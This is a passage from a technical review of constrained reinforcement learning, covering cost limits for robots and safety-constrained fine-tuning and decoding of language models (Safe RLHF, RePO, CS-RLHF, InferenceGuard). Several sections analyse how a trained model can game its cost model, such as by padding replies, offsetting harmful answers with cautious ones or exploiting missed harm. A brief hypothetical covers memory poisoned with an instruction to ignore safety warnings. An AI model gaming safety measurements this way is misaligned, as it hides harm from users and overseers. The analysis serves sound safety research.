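| Point-Gather | 52.5% higher | 36.1% higher |
| Ant-Gather | 41.1% higher | 61.5% higher |

ACPO kept its cost very close to the limit in the Gather tasks. In Grid and Bottleneck it exceeded the limit more often but still did better than the baselines. BVF-PPO broke the limit in Ant-Gather, Grid and Bottleneck. Agnihotri and colleagues show the limits and the reward and cost levels only as curves, without numbers. They also do not say whether they reset the environments during training.

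The comparison with PPO and ATRPO is weaker than it looks. Neither method has a built-in cost limit, so the researchers added a penalty and chose its weight by hand for each task. They call this a Lagrangian formulation, but the weight stays fixed throughout training. In four of the six combinations, these baselines earned the least reward and still broke the limit. Fixed weights often fail this way, so the result is weak evidence about how a multiplier that adjusts during training would perform.

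Other evidence favours adjustable multipliers. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that Lagrangian methods kept to the cost limits more consistently than CPO did in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs.

Each evaluation also starts afresh and lasts 1,000 steps, so it would miss harm that begins later in a long run. The researchers removed the policy's random noise before each evaluation, although the best policy under a limit may need to be random.

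### Limits per episode

Many benchmarks for safe learning limit the total cost per episode. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated robots run as fast as they can under a speed restriction, with a cost limit of 25. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step above the permitted speed has a cost of 1, the robot may speed on 25 steps, or 2.5% of the time, which is an average cost of 0.025 per step.

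The conversion depends on episode length, which varies in these environments. A robot that falls after 100 steps can speed on 25 of them and still meet the limit, even though its rate is 0.25. Discounting can cause a similar mistake. With γ = 0.99, a steady rate of 0.025 gives a discounted total of 2.5, so a designer who enters 25 as the discounted limit allows ten times the intended rate.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, the thesis that includes ACPO, describes many robotics tasks as naturally finite. For example, a robot arm's task may end when it has picked up a cup, and its owner may well care about the harm per cup. The thesis has a separate method for such tasks and tests it with cost limits of 10 and 25 per episode.

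### Constraints on physical robots

Work on physical robots now often uses explicit constraints but seldom uses long-run averages. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* trains controllers in simulation and runs them on a bicycle robot without further training. The simulator ends an episode as soon as the robot exceeds a hardware limit, a technique called *constraints as terminations*. The robot loses all the reward it could have earned later, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to avoid violations.

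Ending the episode after a violation works like a penalty whose size depends on the discount factor γ. If the robot earns 1 per step and γ is 0.99, it loses 0.99/0.01 = 99 units of future reward when the episode ends. A violation that gains more than that still increases its discounted return. Under the average-reward criterion, a termination followed by an immediate restart might not reduce the robot's average reward, which is why ATRPO's training needs a separate penalty for falling.

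*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains why terminations appeal to engineers. Methods with multipliers or cost critics need one value function per constraint, and training becomes less stable as constraints are added. Terminations can handle many constraints with almost no added overhead. The paper also cites two studies of legged robots in which explicit constraints were easier to tune than equivalent reward terms, because the designer could set them in physical units.

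*Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026) uses the constraint in a constrained MDP for a different purpose, as a training aid. An outside force helps the robot stand up during training, and a limit on this force tightens until the robot can stand up without help. The objective is discounted reward rather than average reward.

*Physical AI* describes SafeVLA, which applies constrained learning to robot models that turn images and spoken or written instructions into actions. SafeVLA reduced total safety costs in simulation without lowering the success rate, and some of its behaviour carried over to real pick-up tasks. None of these studies tests average-reward learning on hardware.

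The robot system in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns in the real world using simple geometric rules for safety instead of a constrained MDP. The paper argues that constrained MDPs and *safety shields*, which block dangerous actions before the robot takes them, often need complicated set-ups with several robots or special hardware.

### A rare severe event can fit within the average

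Two hypothetical warehouse robots must each keep their average cost at or below 0.025 per step. Robot A brushes against shelves on 25 of every 1,000 steps, at a cost of 1 each time. Robot B never touches a shelf, but it hits a person once in a million steps, or about every 28 hours at ten steps per second. The designer assigns each of these collisions a cost of 25,000. Both robots have an average cost of exactly 0.025, so both meet the limit.

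If the designer counts every unsafe step as 1, whatever happens in it, Robot B even looks 25,000 times safer than Robot A.

Raising the cost of hitting a person would help in principle. To allow at most one hit in ten years of continuous operation, about 3.2 billion steps, the designer would have to set the cost of each hit at 80 million. But the robot would have to learn from events that almost never happen in training. At the permitted rate, the chance of a hit in a million training steps is about 0.03%, so the estimated cost is nearly always zero, and when it is zero the multiplier does not rise. The rarity of hits also makes testing slow. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten years, the robot would have to run for about thirty years without hitting anyone.

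### Limits that every run must meet

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, argue that keeping a car in its lane on average could be catastrophic. They want an *almost-sure constraint*, which every run must meet with probability 1. Their method gives the robot a budget for total discounted cost and adds the remaining budget z to the state. After each step,

z becomes (z − cost)/γ

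Once z is negative, the robot receives a large penalty n at every step. The change affects only the environment, so any standard learning algorithm can train on it. The policy can become more careful as its budget runs low, and one policy can learn to handle several starting budgets.

The limit holds in every run, but dividing the budget by γ makes late harm count for very little, as in other discounted limits. With γ = 0.99, an unused budget of 1 grows to about 100 after 460 steps, and the robot may then do 100 units of harm at once. Without discounting, the budget never grows, so the long-run average cost of an endless run has to be zero.

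In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study the undiscounted version for tasks that end. They show that the policy must depend on how much damage has been done so far. If one action earns a reward but does one unit of damage, and another ends the task safely, the best plan under a damage budget of three units is to take the first action three times and then stop. A policy based only on the current state cannot follow this plan because it doesn't track how many times the first action has been taken.

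They also calculate the smallest budget that makes each action safe:

smallest budget = max over possible next states of (damage on the way + smallest budget needed from there)

The maximum covers every possible outcome, however unlikely, which makes the limit very strict for the warehouse robot. An overheated motor can stay hot for any number of steps, so driving fast needs an infinite budget. The chance that it stays hot for more than 90 steps is about 10⁻²⁰, but the robot still has to drive slowly forever. It then earns 0.5 per step, compared with 0.65 under the average limit of 0.1.

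*Sauté RL* avoids this in practice because its penalty n is finite, so a 10⁻²⁰ chance of incurring it barely matters. Sootla and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the strict one as n grows, but with any fixed n, the trained policy may still take small risks.

### Limits on single steps and on the worst outcomes

A designer can also limit the cost of each step. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a simulated HalfCheetah, where the cost is the amount by which the largest joint torque exceeds 0.5. The cost must stay below 0.1 at every step, so the torque must stay below 0.6. When trained with changes in gravity, the method stayed within the limit and earned the most reward in tests with such changes.

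This is a natural way to protect a joint, because one step of excessive torque can break it. The approach is a poor fit for costs that a robot can tolerate in small amounts. For example, the warehouse robot could never drive fast if it weren't allowed to overheat at all.

A compromise is to limit the average cost over the worst outcomes, known as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Suppose the average is over the worst 1% of 1,000-step shifts. Robot A has a total cost of 25 in every shift, so its CVaR is 25. Robot B has a hit, with a cost of 25,000, in one shift out of 1,000 and no cost in the rest. Shifts with a hit make up a tenth of its worst 1%, so its CVaR is 2,500. A limit of 25 would allow Robot A but rule out Robot B.

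However, only one shift in a hundred directly informs the estimate, and a hit that never occurs in the data adds nothing to it. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) considered CVaR for arms that work beside people but chose an ordinary constrained MDP, citing the difficulty of learning a whole distribution of outcomes and the need to tune the risk settings.

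CVaR also needs a finite period. In an ergodic environment, every endless run has the same average cost, with probability 1. The worst 1% of endless runs are therefore no worse than the rest, and a CVaR limit on the long-run average is the same as an ordinary limit. To catch Robot B, the designer has to choose a finite period, such as a shift or a service life, and the average-reward guarantees do not cover such a limit.

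## Fine-tuning language models under a safety limit

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process is an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. An episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually tunes such a model in three stages:

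1. **Imitation.** The model learns to reproduce example answers. The result is the reference model.
2. **Reward model.** People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score R. Under the usual *Bradley–Terry* assumption, a person prefers the first response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))). This is 73% if its score is 1 higher and 95% if it is 3 higher.
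3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model generates responses and learns to raise their average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL term discourages strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

The reward model scores complete responses, so the language model gets its score only after the last token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training usually doesn't discount rewards and that researchers sometimes treat the whole response as a single action.

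### Why one score hides the trade between help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks. Another gives a complete, well-organized answer, which makes it more helpful but also more harmful. A rater who must choose one as better has to weigh harm against helpfulness, and raters will weigh them differently.

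A single score also loses information. A response that scores 2 may be mildly helpful and harmless, or very helpful and somewhat harmful, so a designer can't use the score to limit harm separately.

Dai and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained on separate labels.

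### How Safe RLHF works

Safe RLHF labels and models harm separately from helpfulness, and sets a limit on it. Raters first check each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives each response a score C. It learns to score the more harmful of two responses higher from the harmlessness rankings, and to score harmful responses above 0 and safe ones below 0 from the labels.

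Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every possible response. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they replace it with

average of C over prompts and responses ≤ b

where the limit b was 0 in the first round of training and −3 afterwards. This is a constrained MDP with a primal-dual method. Its multiplier update is

λ_new = λ · exp(α · λ · (average cost − b))

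where α is a step size and the average cost is a moving average over recent responses. With α = 0.04, a multiplier of 1 and an average cost 2 above the limit, the multiplier grows by about 8% per update. A multiplier of 0.1 grows by only 0.8% under the same violation, so a multiplier that has fallen during a safe period is slow to recover.

The experiments began with Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Dai and colleagues reproduced by tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They ran three rounds of Safe RLHF, each with new responses, new human labels and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers (*red-teaming*) and added the successful prompts to the data.

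On a separate set of evaluation prompts, raters judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful. After three rounds, this fell to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means a rater would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness.

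This is a large improvement, but the multiplier accounts for only part of it. Each round also added fresh labels and harder prompts, which would probably have helped a model with a fixed penalty too. Comparing Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100 is a fairer test of the multiplier. With weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, training improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on both objectives in GPT-4's comparisons. The comparison included no weight between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have found a better one.

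Dai and colleagues trained only on single-turn conversations. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text and reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

### Averages per conversation and per token

Safe RLHF limits the average cost over prompts rather than over time. But if a deployed model handles an endless series of independent conversations with the same mix of prompts, the average cost per conversation approaches the expected cost of one conversation, so the limit also applies to the long-run average.

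Most of the difficulties in average-reward learning also disappear here. Each conversation starts afresh, so every policy keeps returning to the same starting point. Nothing the model writes in one conversation affects a later one, so the critic's predictions only need to extend to the end of the current conversation. Treating the problem as an average-reward CMDP therefore adds nothing to the ordinary formulation for tasks that end.

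The unit of the average does matter. If the designer treats each token as a step, as in the MDP above, the long-run average is

average cost per token = expected cost per conversation / expected tokens per conversation

A model can lower its average harm per token by writing longer replies, just as a policy can lower its average by making its episodes longer. If the expected harm is 0.02 per conversation, padding replies from 200 to 400 tokens halves the average from 0.0001 to 0.00005 per token without reducing the harm to users.

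The penalised reward has the same flaw. If each conversation also earns a reward of 1, the penalised reward per token is (1 − 0.02λ) divided by the length. This is positive when λ is below 50, so shorter replies raise it, and negative when λ is above 50, so longer replies raise it. Counting each conversation as one step removes both incentives. Counting each reply as a step would not be enough for longer conversations, because a model could lower its average harm per reply by adding harmless turns.

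The rate of harmful responses also depends on the mix of prompts, and training sets often include many malicious ones. If a model responds harmfully to 10% of malicious prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones, its overall rate is about 2% when a fifth of the prompts are malicious, but only 0.2% when one in a hundred is. A limit on the training average is therefore a poor guide to the rate in use unless the designer knows the mix or sets a separate limit for each type of prompt.

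### When one conversation affects the next

Many assistants now store information between conversations, and this breaks the assumption of independence. Let an assistant cause harm in 1% of conversations when its memory is clean and in 20% when its memory contains a bad instruction, such as one to ignore safety warnings. It picks up such an instruction in 1% of conversations with a clean memory and loses it in 4% of conversations after that. In the long run its memory is bad 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 20% of the time, and its rate of harm is

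0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048

In a test with fresh conversations, the assistant would average 0.01 and wrongly pass under a limit of 0.02. Using the long-run average would correctly rule it out in this case.

A limit on average harm per attempt doesn't account for users who keep trying. If a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of getting help at least once. The average rate is still 5% per attempt, no matter how many times the user tries. If one success is enough to do serious damage, the designer should limit the probability of success per user rather than the average.

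Language model agents that work for days in the same files or accounts are the closest equivalent to the robot without resets. An early mistake can affect everything that follows, and there may be no natural place to end an episode. A limit on the long-run average would suit small, frequent problems such as wasted computation, but severe ones such as a deleted database need a limit on each run.

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this kind of continuing interaction, which can go on indefinitely. Their state contains the prompt and the interaction history. They use discounted totals, arguing that immediate outcomes usually matter more than distant ones, and require the discounted total of harmlessness to stay above a minimum.

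Liu and colleagues' two algorithms need no reward or cost model. Raters compare pairs of interactions for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and the algorithms convert the share of raters who prefer each interaction into a difference in value between the two. Raters also judge whether single interactions are harmful, and the algorithms use these judgments to update the multiplier. Liu and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge to the best allowed policy and that the data and computation they need grow only polynomially.

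However, the proof doesn't cover the language models used in practice. It assumes finitely many states and a policy that can set the probability of every action in every state independently. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, so no computer could store such a policy.

Converting votes into values also becomes hard when one interaction is much better than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, about one rater in 22,000 picks the worse interaction if the values differ by 10, and about one in 163,000 if they differ by 12. Telling a difference of 10 from a difference of 12 would therefore take a huge number of comparisons.

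The length of a step determines how much discounting reduces the weight of late harm. If a step is one token and γ is 0.99, harm after 500 tokens has a weight of less than 0.007, so harm at the end of a long reply could count for almost nothing toward the safety limit. If a step is a whole reply, the same γ gives an effective horizon of roughly 100 replies.

None of these language model methods uses the average-reward criterion. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* covers both language models and the average-reward method ACPO, but for language models it uses a separate method, MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above chosen thresholds. Average-reward training of language models may exist elsewhere, but the prominent safety methods work with whole responses.

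### How safe responses cancel unsafe ones

Safe responses can offset unsafe ones across prompts, just as safe steps can offset unsafe ones over time. Take 1,000 prompts and a cost model that gives 990 responses a score of −1 and the other 10 a score of +50. The average is

(990 × (−1) + 10 × 50) / 1,000 = −0.49

which satisfies a limit of 0. Even 19 responses with a score of +50 would be within the limit. If the safe responses became more cautious and scored −2 instead of −1, the limit would allow 38. So a model can come within its limit by making polite refusals even more careful, without fixing a single harmful answer.

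A stricter limit can still allow harmful responses. If 90% of responses score −8.9 and 10% score +50, the average is −3.01, which satisfies the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in later rounds. The scores of safe responses have no fixed lower bound, so no limit on the average score can guarantee a maximum share of harmful responses.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their starting model's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer, because the constraint was already satisfied and the method could mainly optimize helpfulness.

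#### Rectified Policy Optimization

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only positive costs. It replaces C with max(0, C), so safe responses count as 0 and cannot offset anything. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the average becomes 10 × 50/1,000 = 0.5, and it reaches 0 only when every response is safe. Each training step works as follows:

1. Generate responses to a batch of prompts and score them with the reward and cost models.
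2. For safe responses (C ≤ 0), improve the reward alone.
3. For unsafe responses, improve (reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ).
4. Increase λ in proportion to the average of max(0, C) over the batch, up to a fixed maximum.

The weight λ never falls, because max(0, C) is never negative. For the same reason, no policy can bring max(0, C) strictly below its limit of 0, so the Slater condition fails. Peng and colleagues therefore describe λ as a growing penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier.

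RePO aims to make every response safe but does not guarantee it. A language model normally gives every possible response, including unsafe ones, a nonzero probability, so λ keeps rising until it reaches its maximum. λ then acts as a fixed penalty, and the model may keep producing some unsafe responses if they earn enough reward.

Peng and colleagues published the method at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, but the results below come from a preprint version. All methods started from Alpaca-7B or from Llama3.2-3B, a smaller and newer model that had already been trained on example answers. SACPO, one of the baselines, learns directly from preference pairs without reinforcement learning and trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other.

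| Starting model | Method | Change in reward score | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
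| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B shows the cancellation clearly. Its responses have an average cost of −6.92, far below 0, yet the same cost model classifies 23% of them as unsafe. RePO cuts this share to under 9% and slightly raises the reward score.

The Llama comparison is also more reliable than the Alpaca-7B one, which used released Safe RLHF and SACPO models whose training may have differed from RePO's in other ways.

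RePO's training used the same cost model that later scored its responses, which favours it in that column. GPT-4, a separate judge, also ranked RePO first but rated only about 70% of RePO's responses safe. That figure can't be compared directly with the cost model's percentage, because GPT-4 judged responses to a different selection of prompts.

#### Certifiable Safe RLHF

CS-RLHF, a method from Pandit and colleagues, makes two changes to Safe RLHF. It uses a cost model with scores between 0 and 1, and it replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit.

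The new scale reduces cancellation. If harmful responses score 1 and safe ones 0, the average cost is the share of responses that are harmful. The 10 harmful responses out of 1,000 then give an average of 0.01, and making the other 990 more cautious doesn't lower it. But instructions for a weapon and a mildly offensive joke may both score 1. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not capture degrees of harm.

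CS-RLHF applies its safety constraint in expectation, so despite its name it does not certify single responses. Pandit and colleagues give the reason that a limit on every response would make training brittle. They state a theorem that a penalty weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the average within ε of the limit, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. But the proof assumes that the best allowed policy has a non-negative average reward. Without this assumption, the weight has to be twice as large.

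Human raters compared the models' responses to 1,172 prompts, including *jailbreaks*, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives CS-RLHF's win rate, counting each tie as half a win. P-SACPO is a variant of SACPO.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54% | 59% |
| SACPO | 60% | 52% |
| P-SACPO | 57% | 51% |

According to the abstract, raters preferred CS-RLHF in about 60% of comparisons for both qualities, but CS-RLHF reached that level on only one quality against Safe RLHF and only one against SACPO. Its harmlessness advantage over the two SACPO variants is small.

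The results on jailbreaks look much stronger. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the model trained with CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses, while the one trained with Safe RLHF gave only 22. But CS-RLHF's own cost model scored the responses, so the test partly measures how well the CS-RLHF model learned to score well on that cost model.

With a larger penalty weight of 30, all responses were in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. A penalty on only the excess over the limit should not cause this, so the loss probably comes from something the theorem does not cover, such as small-batch averages that exceed the limit by chance.

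Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, so the comparison with Safe RLHF cannot show which change helped. They list separating the two effects as future work.

### Errors in the cost model

All the methods that use a cost model limit the score it assigns, and that score can be wrong. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test responses as safe or harmful. Its accuracy was about 85% in the second and third rounds, perhaps because red-teaming had added harder cases. When the task was to pick the more harmful of two responses, its choice matched the raters' choice about 75% of the time in every round.

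A cost model with good average accuracy can still give a poor signal when harmful responses are rare. Suppose it classifies both harmful and safe responses correctly 86% of the time, and 2.45% of responses are harmful, the rate at the end of Safe RLHF. Out of 1,000 responses, it correctly flags about 21 and wrongly flags about 137. Only 13% of the flagged responses are harmful, so a strong penalty on flagged responses would mostly teach the language model to avoid harmless answers.

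Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model scored many safe responses as unsafe. Out of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF, the cost model accepted only 94, although human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. One response it scored as unsafe told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model also marked down a refusal that contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

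In Peng and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a released Safe RLHF cost model accepted more than 90% of the responses from the Alpaca-based Safe RLHF model. The prompts differed, and the versions or cut-offs may have differed too. The gap is large enough that a designer should check a cost model on the prompts it will be used on.

Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the rankings. If raters rank two safe responses, the cost model has to give one of them a higher score. K responses to a prompt give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example with about five responses, a safe response gets a score of +0.1.

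But in the training formula that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison also includes the safety labels of both responses. The weight on the labels therefore grows as fast as the weight on the comparisons, and with this weighting the same safe response scores −0.45. So although the false alarms are real, this explanation for them is doubtful.

Missed harm is more dangerous because training makes it more common. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible harmful answers, and the cost model scores 95 of them as harmful and 5 as safe. It looks 95% accurate on a random sample, but reinforcement learning shifts probability towards answers with a high reward and a low measured cost, including the 5 that the cost model misses. The measured cost can fall to 0 while the language model still answers harmfully every time. The KL term slows this shift by keeping the language model close to its reference,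 and new labels in each round can catch some of the missed answers.

Counting only positive costs, as RePO does, cannot help if harmful responses have negative scores. A better optimiser, such as the optimistic primal-dual method of Li and colleagues, cannot help in that case either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a method with probabilistic guarantees. But the limit applies to the cost model's score, so harm that the cost model misses can remain.

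Liu and colleagues replace the cost model with human raters, which avoids this kind of exploitation only to the extent that the raters are reliable. Dai and colleagues' raters agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time.

Human reviewers can still test a claimed rate directly after training. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are harmful, they need a random sample of 299 responses with no harmful ones. For a rate below 0.1% they need 2,995, and for a rate below one in a million they need about three million. The sample has to come from real use, since the rate depends on the mix of prompts.

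## Applying a safety limit while a language model generates text

A developer can also enforce a limit while the model generates a reply, without changing its weights. The model generates candidate text, reward and cost models score it, and a program called a *decoder* uses the scores to pick the next token or the final reply.

The main advantage is that the limit can change from one request to the next. A hospital may want frank answers about overdoses that a homework helper for children should not give. Fine-tuning normally requires a separate training run for each limit, while a decoder only requires a different setting. The disadvantages are that every reply takes more computation and that anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the decoder.

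### The reweighted distribution

Let p(y) be the probability that the frozen model, which serves as the reference model, gives reply y to a prompt. As in fine-tuning, the aim is a distribution q over replies that has a high reward and a low cost but stays close to p:

maximise E_q[r(y) − λ·c(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where λ is the multiplier and β sets how closely the output follows the reference model. For a fixed λ, the solution is

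q_λ(y) = p(y) · exp((r(y) − λ·c(y))/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r − λ·c and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q_λ)

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is 0 if q equals q_λ and positive otherwise, so q_λ is the best choice.

Take β = 1 and a prompt with three possible replies, of which only A is harmful.

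| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Cost | Probability with λ = 0 | Probability with λ ≈ 2.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 64.8% | 10.0% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 23.6% | 60.2% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 11.6% | 29.8% |

Without a penalty, the three replies have weights of 0.5 × e¹ = 1.359, 0.3 × e^0.5 = 0.495 and 0.2 × e^0.2 = 0.244. To bring A down to 10%, its weight must fall to a ninth of the other two combined, which is 0.082. This gives λ = ln(1.359/0.082) ≈ 2.81.

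One reply in ten is still harmful, which is the most that a limit of 0.1 on the expected cost allows. A multiplier of 5.20 reduces the share to 1% and one of 7.52 reduces it to 0.1%. No finite multiplier reduces it to 0, so the decoder has to discard reply A to rule it out.

The probability of A also depends on β. With no penalty on cost, it is 99.6% if β = 0.1, because the reward then dominates, and 51.5% if β = 10, close to the reference model's 50%.

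### Finding the multiplier without retraining

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this formula to choose λ before the model is deployed. The formula gives the best policy for any λ without the delay of primal-dual training, and that policy's expected cost never rises as λ rises. A binary search can therefore find the λ at which the expected cost equals the limit.

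The researchers generated 20 replies to each of 2,000 prompts and estimated λ from the replies' scores. They then repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used a value near the top of the range of estimates in case the prompts in actual use differed from the ones they sampled.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over all possible replies. Chittepu and colleagues instead use best-of-N, which generates N replies and returns the one with the highest r − λ·c. This does not sample from q_λ, although they treat it as matching the constrained optimum. In the three-reply example with N = 20, best-of-N returns A almost every time for any λ below 0.5. At λ = 2.81, it returns A only if all 20 samples are A, which happens about once in a million prompts.

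Real prompts switch at different values of λ, so the average cost over many prompts changes more smoothly. The table shows this average for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None works | – |

A limit of −5 can't be met because the frozen model doesn't produce enough low-cost replies to choose from. A developer who needs that limit has to change the model or generate more replies.

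On 1,024 test prompts scored by separate reward and cost models, best-of-20 with the multiplier λ at about 0.6 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other generation-time methods, though Safe RLHF did better still. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, best-of-20 scored about the same with λ at 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. If they are right, the judge's scores provide no independent evidence that the multiplier made the replies safer.

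### Tracking a budget within each reply

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, want every reply to meet the limit, not just the average. Their method, InferenceGuard, takes its budget tracking from *Sauté RL*. In their main tests it works as follows:

1. Start the reply with a safety budget of z = 10.
2. Generate 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
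3. Update the remaining budget of each continuation after every token.
4. Score the continuations that have budget left by how helpful they are, and give the others a large fixed penalty.
5. If none has budget left, try once more, avoiding the tokens that the failed continuations had at each position.
6. Keep the best 32 and return to step 2 until the replies are 128 tokens long, then return the best one.

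One version adds a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters. It takes the language model's internal activations and the remaining budget as input, and predicts whether the reply will stay within the budget and how helpful the finished reply will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five replies to each training prompt.

As in *Sauté RL*, discounting makes an unused budget grow. With the critic's discount factor of 0.999, a budget of 10 grows to only 11.4 over 128 tokens, but it would grow to 74 over 2,000 tokens.

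The tests used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and two models: Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which was trained for safety. A reply counts as safe if its total cost is within the budget.

| Model | Method | Safe | Average reward | Average cost | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| | Best-of-500, fixed penalty weight of 5 | 52.2% | 6.04 | −1.27 | 145 |
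| | Best-of-500, budget | 65.7% | 7.78 | 0.42 | 145 |
| | InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | −0.63 | 65 |
| | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | −1.01 | 71 |
| Beaver | None | 75.9% | 5.83 | −2.89 | 1.2 |
| | Best-of-200, budget | 97.8% | 9.01 | −2.98 | 58 |
| | InferenceGuard | 99.7% | 10.26 | −2.96 | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | −2.94 | 39 |

On Alpaca, best-of-500 with a fixed penalty had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard, yet almost half its replies exceeded the budget. Low-cost replies offset high-cost ones in the average, which also weakens average limits in fine-tuning. The baseline's penalty weight stayed fixed, as in ACPO's tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a calibrated multiplier would perform.

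Replies can be safe without being useful. A version of ARGS, an older decoder that chooses one token at a time, reached a 98.4% safety rate on Beaver when it used the cost model. But its average reward was 0.01, and the published examples of its replies are barely grammatical.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026), which aims to reduce copyright risk, sets a budget for KL divergence from a second, safer model instead of for cost, and carries any unused budget forward. With a budget of 20 for a 200-token reply, a decoder that uses 0.02 per token in the first half can use 0.18 per token in the second.

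### What "almost surely safe" covers

The safety theorem behind InferenceGuard concerns an ideal policy with an infinite penalty for running out of budget. If any unsafe reply had a positive probability, the expected penalty would be infinite. So if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, its replies stay within the budget with probability 1.

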